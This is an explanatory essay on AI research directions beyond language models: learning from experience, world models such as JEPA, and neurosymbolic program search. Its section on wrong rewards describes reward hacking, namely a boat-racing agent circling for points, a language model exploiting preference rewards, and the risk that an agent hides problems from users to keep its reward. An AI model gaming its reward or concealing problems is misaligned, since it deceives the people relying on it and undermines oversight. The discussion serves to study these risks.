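AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate them. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, a conventional chess program already far stronger than any person. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although Stockfish examined about a thousand times as many positions per second. Silver and Sutton add that AlphaZero's new strategies changed how people play chess and Go.

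Three features of board games made this possible. The rules are exact, so the search can work out exactly what position a move leads to. The winner is clear, so nobody has to judge the play. And each game takes very little computing, so a program can play millions of them. A person who played ten a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. Self-play also provides an equally strong opponent at every stage, so the results stay informative. A beginner who always played Stockfish would lose every game and learn little.

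DeepMind's later system AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a video game in which players control armies in real time and can't see most of the map. It first learned by imitating recorded human games, and was much weaker without them. Random play in StarCraft rarely achieves anything worth reinforcing, and this problem is likely to be worse outside games.

### A learned algorithm and a new company

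People designed the learning rules in all these systems. In a 2025 paper in Nature, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues had a program discover one instead. A population of agents practised in many environments. A second network used each agent's experience to produce targets for its predictions and choice of actions, and the agent adjusted its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The program then used gradient descent to change the second network so that its targets would help the agents earn more reward. The resulting rule outperformed all existing rules on the standard set of 57 Atari games. It also beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used to discover it.

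People did not have to design the learning rule, and it worked in environments beyond the games used to produce it. But all the test environments were games or similar simulations, where experience is easy to generate and a program computes the reward. The experiment does not show whether such a rule would help an agent in a laboratory.

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that takes a more extreme position than the 2025 essay, which allowed for agents that begin with human data. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, promises "No pre-training. No imitation." in its announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The agent is supposed to discover everything for itself, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion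 in April at a $5 billion valuation, and that Oh will lead its reinforcement learning. Like Silver, Oh and two of the other new co-founders worked on AlphaStar, so the team knows how useful human games were in that project.

In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using NVIDIA's Vera Rubin processors (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). The company had published no papers, benchmark results or demonstrations when FutureSearch examined it in August. FutureSearch's central forecast for a first public result was November 2027, and it gave a 51% chance that the first headline result would be in games or simulated environments. Another superhuman game player would add little to what AlphaZero showed, but an agent that learned a useful skill from nothing and then used it outside its simulator would be much stronger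 evidence.

### Sutton's big world and the OaK design

In July 2026, Sutton left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's start-up, to start Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". He and his co-founder Javed want to build an agent within five to ten years that has a trillion parameters, never stops learning, and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

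Their reasoning starts from the "big world hypothesis", which says that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator can be. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing. A hiker with room for only one map does better to swap maps along the way than to carry one map of the whole continent, even if the land never changes. By this argument, a system with fixed weights will be at a disadvantage however much data its developers trained it on. The argument is strongest for a small agent in a varied environment. A very large model can store many maps, and researchers would need experiments to find out how many it needs for useful work.

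OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, is Sutton's design for an agent that lives in such a world. An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking until one reaches a door. In the abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, he describes an agent that keeps all its parts learning and builds its own abstractions in five steps. A robot that had just arrived in a laboratory might go through them like this:

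1. It constructs a feature, a signal that it can compute from its sensors, such as whether the centrifuge is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with the model, so that it can consider "open the centrifuge" as one action instead of hundreds of small movements.

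The results of planning show which features are useful, and the robot can build further features from them. Patel thinks the predictive part matters most. Animals evidently learn much more from what they observe than from occasional rewards, and an OaK agent could do the same by learning a model that predicts the results of its actions.

The design also gives every weight its own step size, which could protect the busy units that continual backpropagation leaves exposed. Sutton devised a rule for simple linear predictors in 1992, and *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets it out. If a weight w has the input x, and the prediction is off by δ, the rule is

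β ← β + θδxh

α = e^β

w ← w + αδx

Here α is the weight's step size, θ is a small constant, and h is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. Suppose α = 0.1, θ = 0.1, x = 1 and h = 0.5. The positive h means the weight has recently been rising. If δ = 2, the new example also pushes the weight up, and α grows to 0.111. If δ = −2, the example pushes it back down, and α shrinks to 0.090. The step grows when a weight keeps moving in one direction because the weight is probably learning too slowly, and it shrinks when the weight goes back and forth because the weight is mostly following noise. After many examples, weights that hold settled knowledge should have small steps, so that knowledge is hard to overwrite.

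Oak Lab has extended this rule to neural networks, as NetworkIDBD, and compared it with ordinary gradient descent. The lab also says its methods can learn without storing or replaying old data (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Nobody has yet shown a complete OaK agent doing a difficult task, or that individual step sizes prevent forgetting in a network with close to a trillion parameters.

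Guests on the podcast TalkRL agreed that a capable agent would need many of the behaviours in OaK, but questioned whether designers should build them in or let them emerge from a sufficiently general learner. This is awkward for Sutton, whose 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods with more computation usually beat systems built around people's ideas of how thinking works. His best defence is probably that OaK specifies only how an agent forms abstractions, and that the agent learns the abstractions themselves from experience.

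### Rewards in biology and economics

Silver and Sutton expect faster scientific progress to be perhaps the most transformative effect of learning from experience. They say the world offers many rewards to learn from, including exam results, profits and energy consumption. An agent looking for a stronger material could learn from measurements of tensile strength, and one trying to limit global warming could learn from carbon dioxide levels.

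The first is a good reward because a machine can measure tensile strength in minutes, and the measurement is close to what the engineer wants. The second is nearly useless for learning because there is only one atmosphere, thousands of other causes affect it, and an agent would wait years to see whether a policy had made any difference.

Most of biology falls between them. A robot can test thousands of compounds on cancer cells in dishes, but killing those cells doesn't show that a compound would help patients live longer, since bleach kills them too. Even in a patient, one recovery is little evidence that a drug works. If half of patients recover without a drug and 55% recover with it, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. An agent designing drugs would therefore need more than 3,000 patients,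 and perhaps several years, to find out whether one design was slightly better than no treatment, whereas a chess program gets a definite result from one game.

Learning from experience is even harder in economics. An agent that set a country's interest rate eight times a year would make only 800 decisions in a century. After each one, it would see what happened to prices and jobs, but not what would have happened at a different rate. People would also change their behaviour once they understood the agent's policy, so what it had learned from earlier decisions might no longer apply.

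Learning from experience is also still inefficient, even where the reward is fairly clear. Transformer reports that Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, while Florida requires 50 supervised hours from a learner driver. If the learner averages 30 miles an hour, Waymo's system has driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads. Changing the source of the data doesn't by itself reduce how much a system needs. In sciences where experiments are slow, reducing that need would help more than a new supply of experience.

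### When the reward is wrong

Developers will be tempted to use rewards that are quick to measure, and an agent may then learn something they didn't intend. In OpenAI's early days, researchers trained an agent to race a boat in a video game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a place where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, colliding with other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

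Circling was the right choice given the agent's reward, so more training would only have made the agent better at it. Suppose each circle earns 1 point, finishing earns 50 points once, and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per circle. Circling forever is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100 points, twice the value of finishing.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, sees this as a reason to prefer language models, and thinks the companies that commercialised them first may have "dodged a bullet". He told Transformer that a model trained on a huge sample of human writing picks up roughly normal human values, "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". Such a model can infer from that writing that someone who asks it to win a boat race doesn't want it to go in circles, but an agent trained from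 scratch, only on points, has no source for that knowledge. The same mistake would be much more serious in an agent that managed a hospital or a power grid.

Silver and Sutton concede part of this. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and systems that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they reply that the reward need not stay fixed. They suggest a network that combines measured signals according to a user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and it would then adjust how it combines them based on the user's satisfaction. If an agent in charge of a paperclip factory began to consume too much, signs of human concern would change the reward before the agent did serious damage. They also say that an agent that keeps learning could notice when it is upsetting people and stop, though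 they don't claim that any of this guarantees alignment.

Changing the reward once people became concerned would have fixed the boat, because anyone watching could see it going round in circles and it couldn't influence the researchers. This remedy is weaker for an agent that can affect the feedback it gets. If the highest reward comes from satisfied users, hiding a problem from them may earn as much reward as solving it. A change to the reward may also interfere with an agent's long-term goal. Even when the remedy works, some damage occurs before anyone is concerned.

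Pretraining on human text does not fully protect against this either. DeepSeek's model was pretrained on a great deal of it and still learned to exploit the preference rewards when training went on too long. As developers do more reinforcement learning after pretraining, the values in the text may have less influence on the model's behavior. Marblestone's argument is therefore strongest against Ineffable's plan to start from scratch. An agent that began as a language model and then learned from experience would at least start with some idea of what people want.

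### Simulated experience and synthetic data

A laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments a day would need 120 years to collect as many results as AlphaZero had chess games to learn from. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials take time, and suggest that this may limit how fast AI can improve itself. It would also slow the discoveries they hope for. The obvious workaround is to simulate the experience or have a model generate it.

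Sutton now calls the turn to synthetic data "a big mistake", as The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...* reported in August 2026. He argues that nobody can synthesise data about other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world is microscopic compared with the world itself. Someone also has to decide what data to generate, which brings back the human judgement that *The Bitter Lesson* warned against. AlphaZero's success in learning from games it generated itself doesn't contradict him, because a program can reproduce chess exactly by applying its rules.

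The published evidence on training with synthetic text is mixed. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and their co-authors then found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when developers add synthetic data to the human data. Companies already use synthetic text on a large scale. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and NVIDIA has released a synthetic collection of about 10 trillion. According to The Next Web, Sutton's objection matters least in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

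Even if the big world hypothesis is true, simulators can still be useful for physical tasks, because a simulator only has to capture what matters for the task. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation, varying friction, sizes and other properties so widely that real conditions were like one more variation. The training carried over imperfectly to the real hand, which solved the cube in 60% of trials with moderately scrambled cubes and 20% with the hardest ones.

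Silver and Sutton's essay also relied on simulation, suggesting that a science agent could run simulations and that a materials simulator could supply its reward. Silver still seems to accept this, since Sequoia describes Ineffable's agent as learning "in a world built to teach it". The approach is most promising where scientists know the governing equations and have enough computing power to solve them, as they often do for the stiffness of a crystal. Nobody has such equations for a whole cell or an economy. Researchers would have to train a simulator of these systems on observations, and its errors would be hardest to notice in conditions that nobody had observed.

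## World models that predict the consequences of actions

A world model learns from data how a situation will change, often in response to an action. A learned simulator of a cell would be one example. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries small models of reality and of its own possible actions. People can use such a model to try out a choice without suffering the results, as when a cook foresees that a glass pushed off the table will break. 蒋 also cites Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who complains that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks and that nobody knows how much of the world such a model should cover.

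### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

LeCun's alternative to language models centres on world models. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He objects to predicting raw data because much of it is both unpredictable and unimportant.

Suppose a network is trained to predict the next frame of a video in which a ball rolls past a tree. Each of the 10,000 leaf pixels is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). If training penalises squared error, the best guess for each leaf pixel is grey (0.5), which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel, or 2,500 in all. If the network also puts the ball, which covers 100 pixels, in completely the wrong place, it is off by 1 on the 100 pixels where the ball is and on the 100 where it predicted the ball would be, which adds 200. Misplacing the ball is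 the only mistake that matters to someone trying to catch it, but it makes up about 7% of the total error.

Video generators avoid the grey blur by picking one possible arrangement of leaves, but they then have to compute thousands of details that no robot needs. Language models have a milder form of this problem, because people can describe the same event in many ways and the model has to predict the exact wording. But a language model can give a probability to every possible next token, whereas there are too many possible next frames to list.

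Predicting pixels may waste a lot of computation without preventing a network from learning how things move. Once the network has learned to guess grey for the leaves, it can't reduce its error on them any further, so the ball is all it has left to learn.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he set out in 2022. An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input. When the model includes actions, a training step goes like this:

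1. An encoder E turns the present frame x into an encoding.
2. A predictor P takes this encoding and an action a, and predicts the encoding of the next frame.
3. The encoder turns the real next frame y into an encoding.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the two closer together.

The loss is the distance between them:

loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The model doesn't have to generate the next frame. If the encoder keeps information about the ball and discards information about the leaves, the predictor only has to predict where the ball will go.

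### Collapse and two remedies

An encoder that produced the same output for every picture would make prediction trivial and bring the loss to zero. Researchers call this collapse. Suppose a ball moves from position 1 to position 2, the encoder multiplies a position by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The loss is then

(pw − 2w)² = w²(p − 2)²

The model should learn that p = 2. But if w and p both start at 1, halving w cuts the loss from 1 to 0.25 without teaching the model anything about the ball, and setting w to zero reduces the loss to zero. A model that predicts pixels can't lower its loss this way, because training can't change the pixels. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes a partial collapse, in which the encodings vary in only a few of their dimensions.

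One remedy is to compute the target with a second encoder, which gradient descent does not update. Instead, after each step, the second encoder's weights move slightly towards those of the main one. If the second encoder multiplies positions by v, the loss becomes (pw − 2v)². With v = 1, halving w raises the loss from 1 to 2.25, so shrinking the encoding no longer reduces the loss. But v follows w, and if both drifted to zero, the loss would still be zero. The method usually prevents collapse in practice, but doesn't guarantee it. Balestriero and LeCun compare designing such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

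LeJEPA penalises collapse directly. At each training step, it projects a batch of encodings onto about a thousand random directions, which gives one number per encoding for each direction. A penalty called SIGReg measures how far the distribution of these numbers is from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder would produce a single spike, which incurs a large penalty. If the projections form the same bell curve in every direction, the encodings form a round cloud that uses all dimensions equally, known as an isotropic Gaussian. The full loss is

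loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × SIGReg penalty

with a recommended λ of 0.05.

Balestriero and LeCun proved that, under certain assumptions, this round cloud gives the lowest error when nobody knows in advance what people will use the encodings for. They trained about 50 network designs on a ten-class set of photographs, and all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. On ImageNet's full 1,000 classes, a simple classifier using the encodings of one of their large models reached 79%. These experiments compared different views of the same photograph and involved no actions.

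Das and Chaudhari (2026) have since challenged the theory in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They found that LeJEPA's encodings don't form a round cloud, because reducing the prediction error works against the penalty. With a looser penalty, they matched LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. LeJEPA does prevent collapse, but its penalty seems to be stricter than necessary.

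### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a JEPA could control a robot. The team, mostly at Meta and including LeCun, first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. During training, the network predicted the encodings of hidden patches of each video from the visible parts. The team used a slowly updated second encoder to prevent collapse.

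This stage taught the model how scenes change but not how a robot's actions affect them. The team then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video from DROID, a public collection of recordings of people operating robot arms. Each action was represented by seven numbers describing the change in the hand's position, angle and grip. The recordings included failed attempts, and the model received no information about the task or whether the attempt succeeded.

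To choose an action, the robot uses a picture of the goal:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into encodings.
2. The program draws 800 candidate actions at random.
3. The predictor works out the encoding that each would lead to, and the program measures its distance from the goal.
4. The program draws new candidates around the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds.
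5. The robot carries out the chosen action, which moves its hand by at most about 13 cm, then takes a new image and plans again.

The team tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot recordings. It compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on more than a million recordings and then on all of DROID, while V-JEPA 2's predictor used only 23,000. The averages come from ten trials of each task in each laboratory:

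| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Reach while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Reach while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials, a measured rate of 80% is consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. For the pick-and-place tasks, people also supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the robot grasping the object and one of the object near its destination, so the model didn't have to plan the whole task. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

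V-JEPA 2's developers also adapted Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, to plan in the same way, and tested it in one laboratory. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action, even with a tenth as many candidate actions to consider, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds on the same kind of processor. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2 completed 80% of those with a cup and 50% of those with a box. This is the most direct evidence for LeCun's view about predicting pixels. It isn't conclusive, because V-JEPA 2's developers adapted Cosmos themselves, and a faster video generator could try more candidates.

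LeCun also considers this kind of planning safer. According to VentureBeat, he told Newsweek that JEPA-based systems have goals and "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". But a goal picture leaves out a lot. A robot given a picture of an empty table might clear the table by sweeping the plates onto the floor, if the camera didn't show the floor.

### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun now pursues this work at Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its most substantial publication so far is *H-JEPA* (October 2026), by Zhang, Terver and colleagues, who all list AMI as an affiliation. The paper addresses the problem of long plans.

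If a robot can choose among ten actions at every step, a 12-step task has a trillion possible sequences. Splitting it into three separate four-step problems reduces that to 30,000. H-JEPA splits tasks this way by stacking several JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. Each level's first predicted state becomes the target for the level below, and the bottom level chooses the movements.

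In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of attempts with one level and 73% with three, and the three-level planner used less computation. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%. The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, much as LeCun's argument predicts. A version whose levels all shared one encoding succeeded only a little over half as often as the three-level H-JEPA, so separate encodings evidently helped. They helped less in tasks with objects, where fast and slow changes were harder to tell apart and the higher levels dropped little detail. The three-level planner did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

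A deeper problem appeared with DROID's recordings of real robots. The encoder kept information about the room but discarded information about the robot, so its plans were useless. This happened because rooms, lighting and objects vary from one recording to the next, and the background is the easiest thing to predict. To make the encoder keep the robot, Zhang and colleagues also trained the network to work out which action had come between two successive encodings. The failure qualifies LeCun's idea, because the most predictable part of a scene may be irrelevant to the task.

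With this addition, planning with two levels worked better than planning with one on the DROID recordings. The team did not run the plans on a robot, but scored them by how closely they followed a human operator's path. It named a test on a physical robot as a next step. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) also points out that H-JEPA has to search again each time it acts, and that a bad subgoal at a high level misdirects planning at the levels below.

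French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) describes related papers on financial data and driving. It also credits AMI with *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a large robotics study that came out the same week, but that work was done mainly at Meta. The team trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Error fell smoothly as computation increased, and a formula fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the error of the two largest.

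On a real arm with only one goal picture, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%. Its pick-and-place rate is far below V-JEPA 2's, probably in part because V-JEPA 2 had the intermediate pictures, though the tests also differed in other ways. The team also tried π0.5, which builds on a model trained on images and text and takes written instructions. It did better at pick-and-place, completing 53% of the tasks, but it grasped objects in only 5% of trials and never lifted one. The team suspects it failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the DROID instructions.

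Scale matters for JEPAs too. In a simulated pushing task, no RoboJEPA model succeeded until training had used about 10^22 operations. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that AMI and its competitors say little about what they will sell, and that even some of their partners and suppliers don't know exactly what the companies are planning.

### Worlds made to be seen

Other companies use "world model" for systems that generate scenes people can look at. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic environment that a person or an AI agent can explore. According to Transformer, an agent can stay in one for only a few minutes and can do nothing much more complicated than walk and jump.

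In September 2026, World Labs, which the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, introduced its latest model, which works with text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes (World Labs, *Atlas*, 2026). From one or more pictures, it can generate up to a minute of high-resolution video along a camera path the user chooses. It also generates whatever the pictures don't show. Given one photograph of a garden, it produced imaginary surrounding buildings, but with two more photographs it reproduced the real ones.

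A generated scene can look convincing, which may be all a filmmaker needs, and still be wrong about things a robot needs to know, such as how heavy a crate is or whether the floor is slippery. World Labs has acknowledged that its earlier real-time model and Genie 3 render "what a viewer would see, not what is". Atlas follows the camera precisely, but this doesn't show that it can predict what happens when a robot pushes something.

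Errors are easier to spot in visible predictions than in JEPA's. An engineer can watch a generated video and notice that a cup has passed through a table, but an encoding is a list of numbers, and the engineer needs another network to turn it back into a picture. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to the 2019 language model that came well before ChatGPT.

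### Do language models form world models anyway?

LeCun's critics reply that a language model can develop a world model without anyone designing one, because understanding a situation helps it predict what comes next. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this with Othello, a board game in which players capture an opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. They trained a small GPT-style transformer on lists of moves from millions of games. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, yet almost all the moves the model predicted were legal.

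The team then trained small networks called probes to read the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. The best probes were wrong on fewer than 2% of squares. To test whether the transformer used this information, the team changed its activity to match a board with one disc flipped, and the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This is strong evidence that predicting symbols can produce a model of what they describe, at least for a board with 64 squares and exact rules.

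In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York City. The models chose a legal turn almost every time, but the street map the team reconstructed from the models' predictions contained streets that could not exist. As 蒋 recounts, such a model gave reasonable routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. Vafa told MIT News that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

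The New York study supports LeCun's suspicion that fluent prediction can hide a poor model of the world. But transformers trained on random routes handled detours much better than those trained only on efficient ones, perhaps because the random routes included more of the possible turns. The training data therefore mattered as well as the method, and a JEPA trained only on efficient routes might have the same weakness. Both studies used small models trained on a single task, so they can't establish how well large commercial systems model the world.

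### Robots built on language models

Some developers control robots with models that began as language models. In 2025, Google built its first Gemini Robotics models by training its Gemini language model to produce robot movements as well as text. π0.5, which has similar origins and does not use a JEPA, completed about half of its pick-and-place tasks.

π0.5's success is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark that language systems are completely helpless in the physical world. But π0.5 was also trained on robot recordings, including DROID, so its success doesn't show that text and pictures alone can teach a model to handle objects. If the wording of the instructions caused π0.5 to fail at lifting, a planner that works from a goal picture would avoid that problem.

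Models like π0.5 count against the claim that language models won't lead to progress in robotics. A JEPA might still learn the same skills from less data or plan better in unfamiliar situations. To test this, researchers would need to train both kinds of model on the same recordings and give them the same robot, tasks and goals. The comparison between RoboJEPA and π0.5 came fairly close to this, but one model received pictures and the other written instructions, and their training also differed.

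### What a learned simulator could do for science and work

The most immediate use of world models in a laboratory would be handling objects. A robot that could test hundreds of movements in a model before touching a sample would break less glassware, and might adapt to a new instrument without a programmer's help. World models could also help robots in warehouses, kitchens and building sites, where they encounter arrangements of objects they haven't been programmed for.

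A simulator that predicted the results of experiments would be worth much more. Suppose a chemist has 10,000 candidate compounds, of which ten work. If a simulator correctly identifies all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest as working, the chemist has to test about 110 compounds instead of 10,000. But if the chemist searches a billion candidates and only the same ten work, the simulator would also wrongly flag about 10 million others. Robot planners face a similar risk, because the action with the best predicted result may be one that the model got wrong.

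To make such predictions about chemistry, a model would need measurements from many earlier experiments, because internet video can show a liquid changing colour but not a molecule attaching to a protein. Weather forecasting is an encouraging precedent because suitable measurements exist. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records and beat a leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the quantities tested. It predicts temperature, wind and other measurements directly, rather than predicting encodings as a JEPA does, so the supply of good data probably mattered more than that choice.

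Robotics has far less data. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public datasets and got only 6,692 hours of recordings with actions, some of them simulated. V-JEPA 2 trained on about 150 times as much ordinary video. According to Transformer, start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. These videos show how objects behave, but not the commands a robot would need to produce the same movements. The strongest evidence for JEPA from V-JEPA 2 is that it needed only 62 hours of robot recordings after learning from video. RoboJEPA used over 100 times as much, and its developers estimate that their models are close to the lowest error possible with their current training and data.

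This Week in Robotic Learning describes collecting enough real-world data as "a combination of impossible and expensive", and presents generated worlds as a possible source of cheaper data. But a robot can learn correct physics from a generated world only where the simulation is accurate. The alternative is to collect real data with more robots. One robot running day and night would take about nine months to record 6,692 hours, while 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would record more than that on their first day. Much of the data would be repetitive, and companies won't buy 1,000 robots until the robots are useful. If models like Google's make robots useful before JEPAs do, recordings from those robots could also be used to train JEPAs.

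## Combining neural networks with symbolic rules and programs

LeCun and Sutton both expect a network to form its own concepts during training, which stores those concepts in its weights, where they are hard to read. Neurosymbolic AI does part of the work with rules, programs or logic that a person can read and edit. It revives parts of symbolic AI, an older approach in which people wrote the rules themselves.

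### Why learning beat hand-written rules

In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Transformer notes that this left out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. In 1984 Doug Lenat started a much larger project, Cyc, to write down common sense. If Cyc contains the statements that a daughter is a child, that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile, a program can conclude that seeing your daughter would make you smile.

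Cyc now holds more than 25 million statements, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, which first appeared in Nature in November 2025. But a rule that people love their children has exceptions, and every exception needs another rule. The MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling called turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

Sutton based *The Bitter Lesson* on decades of such projects, in which systems that relied on learning and search repeatedly overtook hand-built ones as computing power grew. He told *Nature* that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

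However, search is one of the methods Sutton favors, and a chess program manipulates symbols when it searches through possible moves. Stockfish now combines this kind of search with a neural network. Sutton's objection therefore applies mainly to knowledge that people put in by hand. Marc Brooker (2025), a software engineer, reads Sutton's essay this way and sees no conflict between the essay and a language model that writes and runs code.

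### What explicit concepts offer

Explicit concepts are easy to combine. Suppose a robot sees objects in eight colours, two materials and three shapes, and has to judge four spatial relations. There are 48 kinds of object and 9,216 possible statements like "the red rubber ball is behind the green glass cube". A system that stores the 17 concepts separately can handle all of these, including combinations it has never seen.

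Jiayuan Mao, who did her doctorate with Kaelbling, built a system in which a neural network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions about how they are related. She told Nature that a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, it reached 92%. This is a large gain in sample efficiency, but on a task where people already knew which concepts mattered.

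A system can also add explicit concepts after training. DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, does this by saving sequences of instructions as new instructions in a library. Suppose a programming language has 16 instructions, and the solution to a problem is the same three-instruction sequence used twice. The system would have about 17 million six-instruction programs to search through. If it has already saved the sequence as a seventeenth instruction, the solution is only two instructions long, and there are 289 programs of that length. DreamCoder's library is a simple version of the ability to add concepts that Cao says a mind should have.

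Neural networks are hard to combine with symbolic rules because a rule that either applies or doesn't gives gradient descent no slope to follow. This is probably part of why LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. One workaround, the logic tensor network, gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

Another option is for the network to write in the symbolic language. In 2023 Lenat and Gary Marcus described asking GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's language. The translation looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object.

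### Searching for the rule behind a puzzle

François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether AI could solve unfamiliar problems efficiently. Each puzzle shows two to six coloured grids before and after a hidden rule changes them. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance, and a few examples are too little data for ordinary training. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, usually combines two or more rules in each puzzle. The median attempt by a person takes 2.3 minutes.

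Program search treats the rule as a short program to be found. Here is a tiny puzzle with one row of three cells, where R, B and G are colours and a dot is a blank:

R · · → · · R

B G · → · G B

1. The system proposes short programs from a fixed set of instructions. Two candidates are "mirror the row" and "move every cell two places right, wrapping round at the edge".
2. It runs them on the first example. Both give the right answer.
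3. It runs them on the second. Mirroring is right again, but moving the cells gives G · B, which is wrong.
4. Among the programs that fit every example, it chooses the shortest and runs it on the test grid.

The last step matters because a program could memorise the two answers. With 16 instructions to choose from, "mirror" takes four bits to write down. Memorising two rows of three cells, with four possible contents per cell, takes at least 12 bits. Under a common rule, each extra bit halves a program's credibility, so mirroring is at least 256 times as credible as memorising. Of the two, only mirroring gives an answer for a new row.

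The number of candidate programs grows very fast with length. This language has about a trillion programs of ten instructions. Narrowing the choice to three plausible instructions at each step would leave only 59,049. Hand-written hints or a neural network can provide that guidance.

### AlexNot and the leading language models

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that uses hand-written hints and no neural network. AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the examples through evolutionary search, repeatedly altering candidates and keeping the better ones. Its pattern-matchers look for the kind of basic features that nearly everyone recognises.

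AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the equivalent of 16 out of 120. It used 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, a neural system called NVARC won the 2025 contest on the data-science site Kaggle with 24.0%, at $0.20 per puzzle, and third place went to a score of 12.6%. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC and got 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. The two systems evidently solve somewhat different puzzles, but the gain over NVARC alone is uncertain because the scores may come from different puzzle sets.

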